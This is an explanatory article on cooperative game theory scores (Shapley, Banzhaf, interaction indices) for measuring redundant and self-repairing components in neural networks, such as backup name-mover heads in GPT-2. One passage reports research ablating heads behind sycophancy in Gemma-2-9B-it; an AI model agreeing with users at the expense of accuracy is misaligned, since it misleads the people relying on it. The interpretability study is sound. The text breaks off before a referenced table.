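# Shapley values and interaction indices for scoring redundant components of neural networks

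## What removing one component at a time misses

One way to score a part of a neural network is to remove it and measure how much worse the output gets. This works poorly when a second part can do the same job, because removing either one alone hardly changes the output, so both look dispensable. Shapley values and interaction indices are more complex alternatives from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups of players earn a payoff together and how to divide it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, use them to measure how much each part contributes to an output and to identify which parts can replace one another.

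### Components and the residual stream

Most of the examples come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back.

The network alternates attention layers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. The head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. An MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that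 number. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream (layer normalisation) and converts it into logits, which are raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more probable next tokens.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a layer, a head or a neuron. In other architectures, a component is any part that an experimenter can remove as a unit, such as a filter in an image network. A component in a transformer can influence the logits in two ways. Its output is a term in the final residual stream sum, and the amount that term contributes to a given logit is its direct effect. Its output also changes what later components compute, because they take it as part of their input.

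### Ablation, patching and the output score

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value, called the ablation baseline, and then running the rest of the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) compares the three common baselines: zeros, the component's mean activation over a dataset, and its activation on some other input. Zero is the easiest to implement but has no special meaning inside the network, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant. The mean preserves that constant and removes only what varies between inputs. The argument for using another input's activation is that zeros and means can push the network into internal states that no real input would produce. The choice of baseline also changes the scores, sometimes by a lot.

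With the third baseline, the experimenter can choose the other input deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Only the landmark differs, so swapping activations between the two tests for components that handle the landmark and not for those that handle, say, English grammar. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run and checking whether the right answer is lost. Denoising tests whether it is sufficient by putting a clean activation into the corrupted run and checking whether the right answer returns. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component.

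Experimenters usually score the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. This suits transformers because each component contributes to the logits roughly linearly. Its effect on probability varies more. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally. However, a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement. Experimenters can detect this by looking at the two logits separately.

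### Two components, either of which suffices

Suppose the score is 1 when the network answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and only two components, A and B, affect it. In an OR arrangement, either component alone is enough for a correct answer, while an AND arrangement requires both.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Score with A and B in place | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only one of them in place | 1 | 0 |
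| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |

In the OR column, removing either component alone has no effect, but removing both loses the whole answer. An experimenter who tests one component at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. In the AND column, the same test overstates the effect, since the two separate losses add up to 2 when there was only 1 to lose. Denoising starts from a fully corrupted run and gives the opposite pattern, because restoring A alone recovers the answer in the OR case and does nothing in the AND case. So neither direction of patching is safe by itself unless the experimenter already knows which arrangement is present.

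Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute the problem with removing one component at a time to the assumption that components are independent, so that removing component A has the same effect whether or not component B is present. This assumption often fails in transformers because the components read from and write to the same residual stream.

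Could a cleverer measurement on the intact network get round the problem? Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that in the worst case it cannot. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is gone, let a be the activation of a backup, equal to 1 unless ablated, and let the output depend on

q + (1 − q)a.

When q = 1, the backup's term is zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing. Changing a slightly also has no effect, since the derivative with respect to a is zero. A third component with activation 1 that feeds into nothing would have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect as the backup, so any score built from those three quantities must give the two the same value. Their effects differ when q = 0, because the output then depends entirely on a. Real backups seldom have exactly zero effect in the intact network, but the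 example shows that the missing information is in a different state of the network, one where another component has already been removed.

### The heads that name Mary

The best-studied real case is a circuit, a subset of a network's components responsible for one behaviour, in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this 124-million-parameter language model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification, or IOI, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Over 100,000 such sentences, they found that the right name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average, and that the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. They attributed most of this performance to 26 of the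 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the position just after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
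| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take on the name movers' role when those are absent |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing several heads at once. They had identified three name movers and, to check that they had not overlooked any copies, ablated all three together, using means as the baseline. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then remeasured every remaining head's direct effect in the damaged network and found heads that now favoured "Mary" but had previously contributed little. They kept eight that belonged to no other group and whose effect exceeded 2 percent, a cutoff they admit was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two favour "John".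 The logit difference also held up partly because the negative name movers counteracted the answer less strongly, and one even began to support it.

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with zeros as the baseline and a single sentence template. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29 (11 percent), while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing the heads separately. Despite the different baselines and sentences, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only a small fraction in both experiments.

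### Passive duplicates and self-repair

Two things could produce such a result. The network might contain duplicates, where two components write the same information on every input and whatever reads it needs only one copy. Removing the first then does not change what the second does. Or a later component might change its output because the earlier one is missing, which is called self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) models self-repair with a toy equation. An input u sets a component's value x = u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u), where f is the contribution of a later component. Suppose f is 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. Removing the first component by setting x to 0 then leaves the output at y = u, because the later component, which contributed 0 in the intact network, now supplies all of it.

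Recording the second component's output before and after removing the first can distinguish the two cases. In the IOI circuit, the tripling of the backups' contribution suggests self-repair. Gong and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact network, and the logit difference dropped by a further 0.57. The backups are therefore somewhat active in the intact network, but much of the compensation depends on their outputs changing.

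McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern outside the IOI task, in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time over 1,209 prompts. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted token's logit, while late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

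Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training technique that encourages spare capacity by switching off random parts of the network. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so backups don't always require it, though it may still have contributed to them in GPT-2. The cause remains unsettled. Some adjustment of this kind seems to happen in normal operation too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer has just written, even when nothing has been ablated. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions.

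Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in every model family they tried, but it was partial on average and varied erratically between tokens, sometimes exceeding the direct effect that was lost. Some of it, possibly 30 percent, occurs without other components compensating for the missing head. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining components' outputs have a larger effect on the logits.

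Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about how this compensation affects one-at-a-time scores, because if 70 percent of a large effect disappears, the remaining 30 percent usually still stands out. That argument is reasonable for heads like the name movers, but it helps little with the backups, whose effects are small because no other component has been removed.

### The network as a cooperative game

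Cooperative game theory starts with a set N of players and a function v that assigns a payoff v(S) to each subset, or coalition, S. For a network, the players are components, and v(S) is the output score when the components in S are left intact and all others are set to their ablation baselines. The theory requires only one number per subset, so the players need not have aims. Wang and colleagues defined such a function, the average logit difference with every head outside a given circuit ablated, though they did not call it a game.

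Their results show why one needs to measure v on more than a few coalitions. With all heads included, v is 3.56, and the 26-head circuit falls 0.46 short of that. A smaller circuit without any backups or negative name movers came within 0.1, so the backups look superfluous when judged on that coalition alone. But when the experimenter removes the same heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the full model keeps working and the smaller circuit collapses. Adding heads also doesn't always increase v, since a negative name mover can lower it.

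In this notation, the single-ablation effect of component i is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), its contribution when everything else is present. Denoising measures roughly the opposite extreme, v({i}) − v(∅), but the match is inexact because the clean activation comes from a run in which all earlier components were intact. A model with 144 heads has 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions, about 2 × 10⁴³. Ablating each head once uses 145 of them, while the Shapley value uses all of them, averaging v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over coalitions of every size.

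## How the Shapley value divides credit among substitutes

Suppose an experimenter ablates every component of a network and then restores them one at a time in random order. Each component gets credit for the change in the output score when it is restored, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The idea dates from 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are the components, and the coalition is the set of components already in place.

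The Shapley value can give credit to redundant components because it averages a component's contribution over all the orders in which components can be restored. In some of those orders, a component is restored before its substitute, so it gets credit for work that the substitute would otherwise have done.

### Two forms of the same average

With n components there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orderings. Write P for the set of components that come before component i in a given ordering. Then

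φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all orderings.

Many orderings share the same P, since neither the order within P nor the order of the components after i affects the difference. If P is a particular coalition S, the earlier components can come in |S|! orders and the later ones in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Grouping the orderings by coalition gives the second form:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that exclude i.

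With three components A, B and C, the weights for A are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for {B} and {C}, and 1/3 for {B, C}. Coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 therefore each have a total weight of 1/3. With n components, each coalition size has a total weight of 1/n, regardless of how many coalitions have that size.

Researchers can compute Shapley values exactly when the set of players is small. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) does so for selected sets of five attention heads, measuring how the log-probability of the reference answer changes for each of the 31 non-empty subsets. The other heads stay intact, so the scores divide only the joint effect of the chosen five. To score all the heads in a model, researchers have to sample orderings or coalitions instead.

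### Four axioms, applied to heads

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one scoring rule satisfies four axioms. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) calls them efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity. Many other works replace linearity with additivity, which is the part of linearity that matters here.

Efficiency means that the scores of all heads add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the intact network's value and its value with every head ablated, so one can read each score as a share of a fixed total. The subtraction matters because a network without its heads can still favour one answer, whereas textbooks usually set v(∅) to 0. Single-ablation effects need not add up to this total, as the OR and AND arrangements show.

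Symmetry requires equal scores for two heads that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. Exact duplicates therefore receive equal credit, even if one is in an early layer and the other in a late one.

A null player is a head that changes nothing in any coalition, and its score must be 0. The null-player condition is much stricter than changing nothing in the intact network. In Gong and colleagues' example, q + (1 − q)a, removing either the backup or the disconnected component from the intact network changes nothing, but only the disconnected component is a null player. The Shapley values are 1/2 for the main component, 1/2 for the backup and 0 for the disconnected one.

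Additivity applies when an output score is a sum of other scores. A head's Shapley value for the logit difference equals its value for the right answer's logit minus its value for the wrong answer's logit. Similarly, its value for a score averaged over many sentences is the average of its values on each sentence. If the score is a probability, its Shapley values can't be split into values for the logits in this way, but averaging over sentences still works. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which scores the filters of image networks, notes that several hospitals could use additivity to score a medical model's neurons on their own private test data and pool only the scores.

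*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that removing one player at a time also satisfies symmetry, null player and additivity, so only efficiency separates this simpler score from the Shapley value. Efficiency is also the most disputed of the four axioms. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), which scores training examples, notes that many applications need only a ranking, which doesn't depend on what the scores add up to. Redundant heads give a better reason to want efficiency. If a mechanism contributes something to the output, efficiency means that the components able to carry it out can't all score zero unless other scores make up the total.

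### Single ablation as the last place in the ordering

The single-ablation effect v(N) − v(N∖{i}) is the credit that component i gets when it comes back last. It is last in one ordering out of n, so

φᵢ = (1/n) × (single-ablation effect of i) + (credit from all earlier places).

In a model with 144 heads, the quantity that single ablation measures thus makes up one part in 144 of the average.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use this split to prove that leave-one-out values (their name for single-ablation effects) are not Shapley values outside degenerate cases. They assume that some component makes a difference at an earlier place, which makes the second term non-zero, and conclude that the sum can't equal the leave-one-out value.

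The last step does not follow, because a non-zero second term can make the two scores equal. If every component adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is in place, its credit is the same at every position, and both scores equal that amount. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use a game of this kind elsewhere in the same paper to show that attention flow, a score computed from a model's attention weights, is a Shapley value. The degenerate cases must therefore include additive games, along with a few coincidences. For example, suppose three interchangeable components have a score of 0, 0, 2 and 3 with none, one, two and three of them in place. The credits by position are 0, 2 and 1, and their average is 1, which equals the credit at the last position.

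The correct condition for the two scores to agree is that a component's average credit over the earlier places equals its credit in the last place. Substitutes fail this condition because their credit shrinks as more of the others are restored. The proof's practical conclusion therefore holds for redundant components.

### Four small games

The first two games are the OR and AND arrangements. In the third, A and B are unequal substitutes. A alone gives a score of 1.0, B alone gives 0.8, and the two together give 1.0. Two components have only two orderings to average.

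| Game | Credit if A comes first | Credit if B comes first | Shapley values | Single-ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 0, B 0 |
| Requires both (AND) | A 0, B 1 | A 1, B 0 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1, B 1 |
| Unequal substitutes | A 1.0, B 0 | A 0.2, B 0.8 | A 0.6, B 0.4 | A 0.2, B 0 |

In the OR game, the first component restored raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the AND game, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score from 0 to 1. Each component is first in one ordering and second in the other, so the Shapley value gives each component 1/2 in both games.

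The unequal pair resembles a main head with a weaker backup. When A comes first, it contributes 1.0 and B adds nothing. When B comes first, it contributes 0.8 and A adds the remaining 0.2. A's Shapley value is therefore (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and B's is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. Single ablation gives B a score of 0, although B can do four fifths of the job alone.

The fourth game is a majority vote among three components, in which the score is 1 if at least two are in place and 0 otherwise. In every ordering, restoring the second component raises the score from 0 to 1, so that component gets all the credit. A is second in two of the six orderings (B, A, C and C, A, B), so its value is 1/3, and B and C get the same. Single ablation gives each component 0, because the other two still form a majority. Restoring one component to a fully ablated network also gives 0, because one vote is not enough, whereas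 the same test gives a nonzero score for either component of an OR pair.

Something close to this vote occurs in real models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take images and text, using pictures that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads that promote the learned answer flips many predictions, and in 85.5 percent of those cases ablating any one head in the group is not enough to flip the prediction. In PaliGemma 3B the share is 35.3 percent, and one head accounts for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

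Part of this redundancy comes from the choice of score. A right-or-wrong score changes only when the prediction flips, but *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also finds that individual ablations lower the learned answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7. If three heads each add a fixed amount to the margin and any two are enough to decide the answer, ablating one head leaves the right-or-wrong score unchanged but lowers the margin by the amount that head added, so single ablation correctly measures each head's contribution to the margin.

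The Shapley value can also miss components that matter. In an example by Ghorbani and Zou, two neurons help only when both are present or both absent, and do harm when only one is present. Suppose the model's score is 1 in the first two states and 0 otherwise. Restoring either neuron first lowers the score by 1, and restoring the other then raises it by 1, so each neuron's contributions average to a Shapley value of 0. Single ablation gives each neuron an effect of 1. A Shapley value of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a component is a null player, though null players always get 0. The example is artificial, but the negative name movers in the IOI circuit show that real heads make contributions of both signs.

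### The Banzhaf value

"At random" can mean something other than a random ordering. One could toss a fair coin for each of the other components to decide whether it is in place, and then measure what component i adds. The average result is the Banzhaf value:

ψᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that exclude i.

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains that it depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the outcome, while the index based on the Shapley value depends on the number of orders in which the voter is pivotal. For two components the values coincide, because each of the two coalitions a component can join has weight 1/2 under both. In the three-way vote they differ. A changes the outcome when it joins {B} or {C}, but not when it joins the empty coalition or {B, C}, so its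 Banzhaf value is 2/4 = 1/2. The three Banzhaf values sum to 3/2 rather than 1, which violates efficiency.

The difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf values grows with the number of components. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so nearly all the weight goes to mid-sized coalitions, which are far more numerous. For one head in a model with 144, about 95 percent of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 60 to 83 other heads, while the Shapley value spreads its weight evenly over sizes 0 to 143. A head's Banzhaf value therefore measures almost entirely what the head adds when about half the others are ablated. If the network no longer works in that state, a head that matters a great deal in normal operation may score close to zero.

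The Banzhaf value is 2-efficient, meaning that if an experimenter merges two components into one unit, the unit's value is the sum of their separate values. Wang and Jia prove that, among all averages of this type, its rankings tolerate the largest worst-case errors in the measured scores. Retraining can produce such errors. When Wang and Jia retrained an image classifier with different random seeds, the Shapley rankings of training examples barely correlated from run to run (0.038, where 1 is perfect agreement), and leave-one-out rankings did no better (0.001). The argument for the Banzhaf value is weaker for ablating heads, which requires no retraining and so avoids the main source of this noise.

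### Equal scores for different arrangements

The OR and AND games have opposite structures and the same Shapley values. Mages and Rohner (2024), in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, show why. They split what two attributes explain into a part unique to each, a redundant part that either one supplies, and a synergetic part that requires both. Applied to components A and B, this gives:

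- score from A alone = unique part of A + redundancy
- single-ablation effect of A = unique part of A + synergy
- Shapley value of A = unique part of A + ½ redundancy + ½ synergy

Ablating a single component counts all of the synergy and none of the redundancy, and restoring one component to an ablated network does the reverse. The Shapley value counts half of each, so it includes both but does not distinguish them. The information needed to distinguish them is in v, and the sign of an interaction index recovers it.

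Researchers disagree about whether the even split between two substitutes is a success. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky count it as one because two representations that play the same critical role get equal, positive Shapley values, while their leave-one-out values are both zero. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gets the same split of 1/2 each in the same game, with two identical models as players, but presents this as a proof that the Shapley value "cannot detect redundancy", because a model that adds nothing beyond its peer still gets credit.

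These scores measure different things. A score meant to identify the heads that can produce the answer should be above zero for both substitutes. The single-ablation effect shows which heads the network could lose, provided only one of them is removed. A positive Shapley value alone doesn't show whether a head is redundant or indispensable.

No score computed from v alone can distinguish a passive duplicate from a self-repairing backup. If two networks have the same final score for every coalition, they also have the same Shapley values, Banzhaf values and anything else derived from those scores. The example q + (1 − q)a yields the OR game even though its backup contributes nothing in the intact network. An experimenter has to look inside the network to tell the two apart, as Gong and colleagues did by freezing the backups.

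### How credit thins as copies multiply

Suppose k components are perfect substitutes, so that restoring any one of them raises the score from 0 to 1. The first one restored gets all the credit, and each is first in 1/k of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k. The Banzhaf value shrinks much faster as k grows. It is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, because a component changes the score only when all k − 1 of its substitutes are left out, and each is left out with probability 1/2. With ten components, the Shapley value is 0.1 and the Banzhaf value is about 0.002.

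Splitting credit among substitutes can mislead anyone who ranks heads by their scores. Suppose ten copies jointly supply a score of 1, and an unrelated head adds 0.15 to every coalition it joins. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.1, while the unrelated head, by additivity, has a value of 0.15 and ranks above them all. A cutoff of 0.12 would keep the unrelated head and discard all ten copies, even though their shared mechanism is more important. The copies' scores still sum to 1, so adding them up corrects the error, but the experimenter must know which heads are copies of one another.

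Duplication also changes the scores of components that have no copies. *What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the effect for variables in a data set, where the score measures how far a set of variables narrows down which record is which. Email addresses and phone numbers are near-duplicates of this kind. Before the duplication of A, both A and B average their contribution alone and their contribution after the other, with weights of 1/2 each. Once A has an exact copy:

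- A's value = 1/3 × (A alone) + 1/6 × (A after B)
- B's value = 1/3 × (B alone) + 2/3 × (B after A)

Suppose components A and B have a combined value of 1, and we add a copy of A. The copy has the same Shapley value as A. The chance that A or its copy comes before B in a random ordering rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so B's value depends more on what B adds when A is already present. If A and B are substitutes, B adds nothing after A, and its value falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the task requires both, B adds everything after A, and its value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while A and its copy get 1/6 each. A head with no copy can therefore score higher than an equally necessary partner only because the partner has a duplicate.

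With substitutes, A and its copy together get 2/3, more than the 1/2 that A had alone. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied this as a form of cheating in which a data seller enters a market under several identities. They prove that in games with diminishing returns, copying can raise the seller's total Shapley credit but not the total Banzhaf or leave-one-out credit. In the example, A's Banzhaf value is 1/2 before the duplication, and the two copies get 1/4 each afterwards. The same arithmetic applies inside a network. When mechanisms are substitutes, the one with more copies gets a larger total share under the Shapley value, even though each copy's own score falls.

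### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, accept that the Shapley value is a poor test of redundancy and propose a different summary of the same contributions. They replace the average with the minimum:

minimum score of i = the smallest value of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all coalitions S that exclude i.

In one example, three input variables form a chain. Each equals the previous one plus noise, and the target equals the third plus noise. The first variable alone explains 1 unit, the second 2 and the third 3, and any combination explains only as much as its best member. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so the second variable looks useful although it adds nothing to the third. Scoring each variable by its smallest marginal contribution to any combination of the others gives 0, 0 and 1.

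MinShap assumes what Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which means that a component that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing that one. Given this assumption and contributions that are never negative, they prove that the minimum contribution is zero exactly when the single-ablation effect is zero. MinShap therefore gives both members of an OR pair a score of 0, as single ablation does. Discarding every component that scores zero would remove both members and lose the answer they provide. Zheng and Raskutti's feature-by-feature selection requires a unique smallest set of sufficient features, which perfect substitutes don't have, because {A} and {B} are equally small and each suffices.

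MinShap's advantage over single removal is that it is more stable when v comes from noisy estimates. In four simulated problems with 20 input variables, Zheng and Raskutti measured how similar the selected sets were from one simulation to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. MinShap scored 0.78 to 0.98, while removing one variable at a time scored 0.67 to 0.74. This stability helps someone choosing variables for a statistical model, but it doesn't help to find backup heads.

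Zheng and Raskutti suggest that the method could extend to attention heads and circuits if these behave almost independently under ablation. They warn that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or a network that reconfigures itself after an ablation may violate null monotonicity. Exact copies do not violate it, since a component that adds nothing beside its copy also adds nothing to any larger set containing the copy. An AND pair does, because A adds nothing to the empty coalition but adds the full value once B is present.

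Redundancy causes the same problem when a substitute works only in some states of the network. Suppose A and B can each produce the answer, and a third component C switches B off. A adds nothing to {B}, because B already produces the answer, but it adds 1 to {B, C}. A's minimum score is therefore 0, so MinShap would discard it, even though A is the only one of the three whose removal from the intact network loses the answer.

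## Measuring interactions between pairs and larger groups

The OR and AND games have the same Shapley values, but a score for the pair can tell them apart. For components i and j, and a set T of other components that stay in place (the context), the pair difference is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The pair difference for components i and j is what i adds to the score when j is in place, minus what i adds when j is ablated. Swapping i and j doesn't change it. In an OR pair, where either component is enough for a score of 1, i adds nothing with j and 1 without it, so the difference is 0 − 1 = −1. In an AND pair, where both are needed, i adds 1 with j and nothing without it, so the difference is 1 − 0 = +1. If each component adds a fixed amount, the difference is 0. A negative sign therefore indicates substitutes, and a positive sign indicates partners.

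The unequal substitutes that score 1.0 and 0.8 alone and 1.0 together have a pair difference of −0.8. Its size, 0.8, is the part of the score that either component can produce alone. In Mages and Rohner's terms, the pair difference of two components equals their synergy minus their redundancy, so a pair with equal amounts of both gets 0, as does a pair with neither.

This reading of the sign assumes that the components raise the score. Suppose two components suppress the answer, and the score falls by 1 whether one or both are present. They are substitutes, but their pair difference is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found this in a model that predicts house prices. Most of the influential pairs of input features were substitutes, and when the features pushed the predicted price below average, their interaction was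 positive. The same would happen with redundant negative name movers in the IOI circuit, so one has to interpret the sign of the interaction together with the sign of the separate effects.

### Ablating pairs in the intact network

The cheapest context to measure is the one where every other component is in place. There the pair difference becomes

(loss from removing i) + (loss from removing j) − (loss from removing both).

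Measuring the interaction between two components takes one joint ablation in addition to the two single ones. The interaction is the sum of the two separate performance losses minus the joint loss. It is negative for substitutes because each compensates when only the other is removed, so removing both reduces performance by more than the two separate losses combined.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, in Google's open language model Gemma-2-9B-it. They induced it with system prompts that describe different agreeable personalities. For a personality that agrees to preserve harmony, they ablated heads singly and in pairs by setting them to zero. They measured the damage by the KL divergence, which reflects how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the unablated run.

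| Heads (layer.head) | Sum of separate divergences | Joint divergence | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

Jain and colleagues call pairs with ratios above 1 synergistic and those below 1 strongly redundant. The pair difference is interpreted the opposite way, because extra damage from removing both components together indicates that they are substitutes.

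The low ratios also don't fit pairs of heads that simply depend on each other. For a strict AND pair, removing one head does as much damage as removing both, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 0.5 means that removing both heads did less damage than removing the more damaging one alone. Removing the other head must have undone part of that damage, which suggests that the two push the output in opposite directions.

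Even this reading is uncertain, because the score is a KL divergence, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two heads each add a fixed vector to the logits and don't interact. If the vectors are identical, removing both heads doubles the change and quadruples the divergence, so the ratio is 2. If the vectors are opposite, the changes cancel and the ratio is 0. If they are perpendicular, the ratio is about 1. All six ratios in the table lie between 0 and 2, so heads that don't interact could have produced all of them. The logit difference doesn't have this problem, because fixed contributions to it add up.

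Even with a suitable score, ablating pairs in the intact network misses larger groups of substitutes. If three components can each do the whole task alone, removing any one or two of them causes no loss in performance, so the pair difference is 0. To detect the redundancy, the experimenter has to measure the pair with the third component already removed.

### Three ways to average over contexts

An interaction index combines the pair differences from all contexts into one number per pair. Indices differ in how much weight they give each context. The three below all extend the linearity, symmetry and null-player axioms from single components to groups. Those axioms plus efficiency determine a unique score for single components but not for pairs, so each index needs a further condition.

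The oldest of the three is the Shapley interaction index:

Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T), summed over all contexts T that exclude i and j.

This index is the average pair difference when i and j are fused into a single player, the players are put in random order, and the context is whatever comes before the fused player. Every context size from 0 to n − 2 then gets the same total weight. The recursive axiom singles out this index. For pairs, it requires the index to equal i's Shapley value when j is always in place minus i's Shapley value when j is always ablated. An experimenter could therefore compute Shapley values for all the other heads twice, first with head j in place and then with it ablated, and subtract the second set from the first to get j's interaction with each of them.

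The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. Its scores for single components are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the pair scores are not shares of that total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues restore efficiency with the Shapley-Taylor index. The experimenter chooses the largest group size to score. If that is 2, each single component gets only what it adds to a fully ablated network, v({i}) − v(∅), and each pair gets

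Σ [2 |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × Δᵢⱼ(T).

The Shapley-Taylor index for components i and j is their average pair difference when the components already present are those that precede both in a random ordering. The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. Here that point is the empty coalition, and the pair scores correspond to the remainder. The extra condition, called interaction distribution, covers cases where the score changes only once every member of some group is present. Sets smaller than both the group and the chosen maximum size then get no credit for the group's effect.

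Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this pushes too much onto the largest groups and leaves single scores that depend on one unusual state. They start from another property of Shapley values, which is that they are the solution to a regression problem. Faith-Shap looks for one score per component and one per pair such that, for every coalition S, the scores of the components and pairs inside S add up as closely as possible to v(S) − v(∅). The fit must be exact for the full network, which guarantees efficiency. Elsewhere it minimises the squared error, with more weight on nearly empty and nearly complete coalitions. Without the pair scores, the same fit gives the Shapley values. With them, each pair gets

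Σ [6 (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 1)! / (n + 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(T).

The indices also differ in how they handle an effect that belongs to a group of three. This effect is the group's dividend, the part of the score that no smaller subset accounts for. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, describe it as an AND relationship that disappears if any member is absent. The last column of the table shows where a three-way dividend of size d goes when the experimenter scores nothing larger than pairs.

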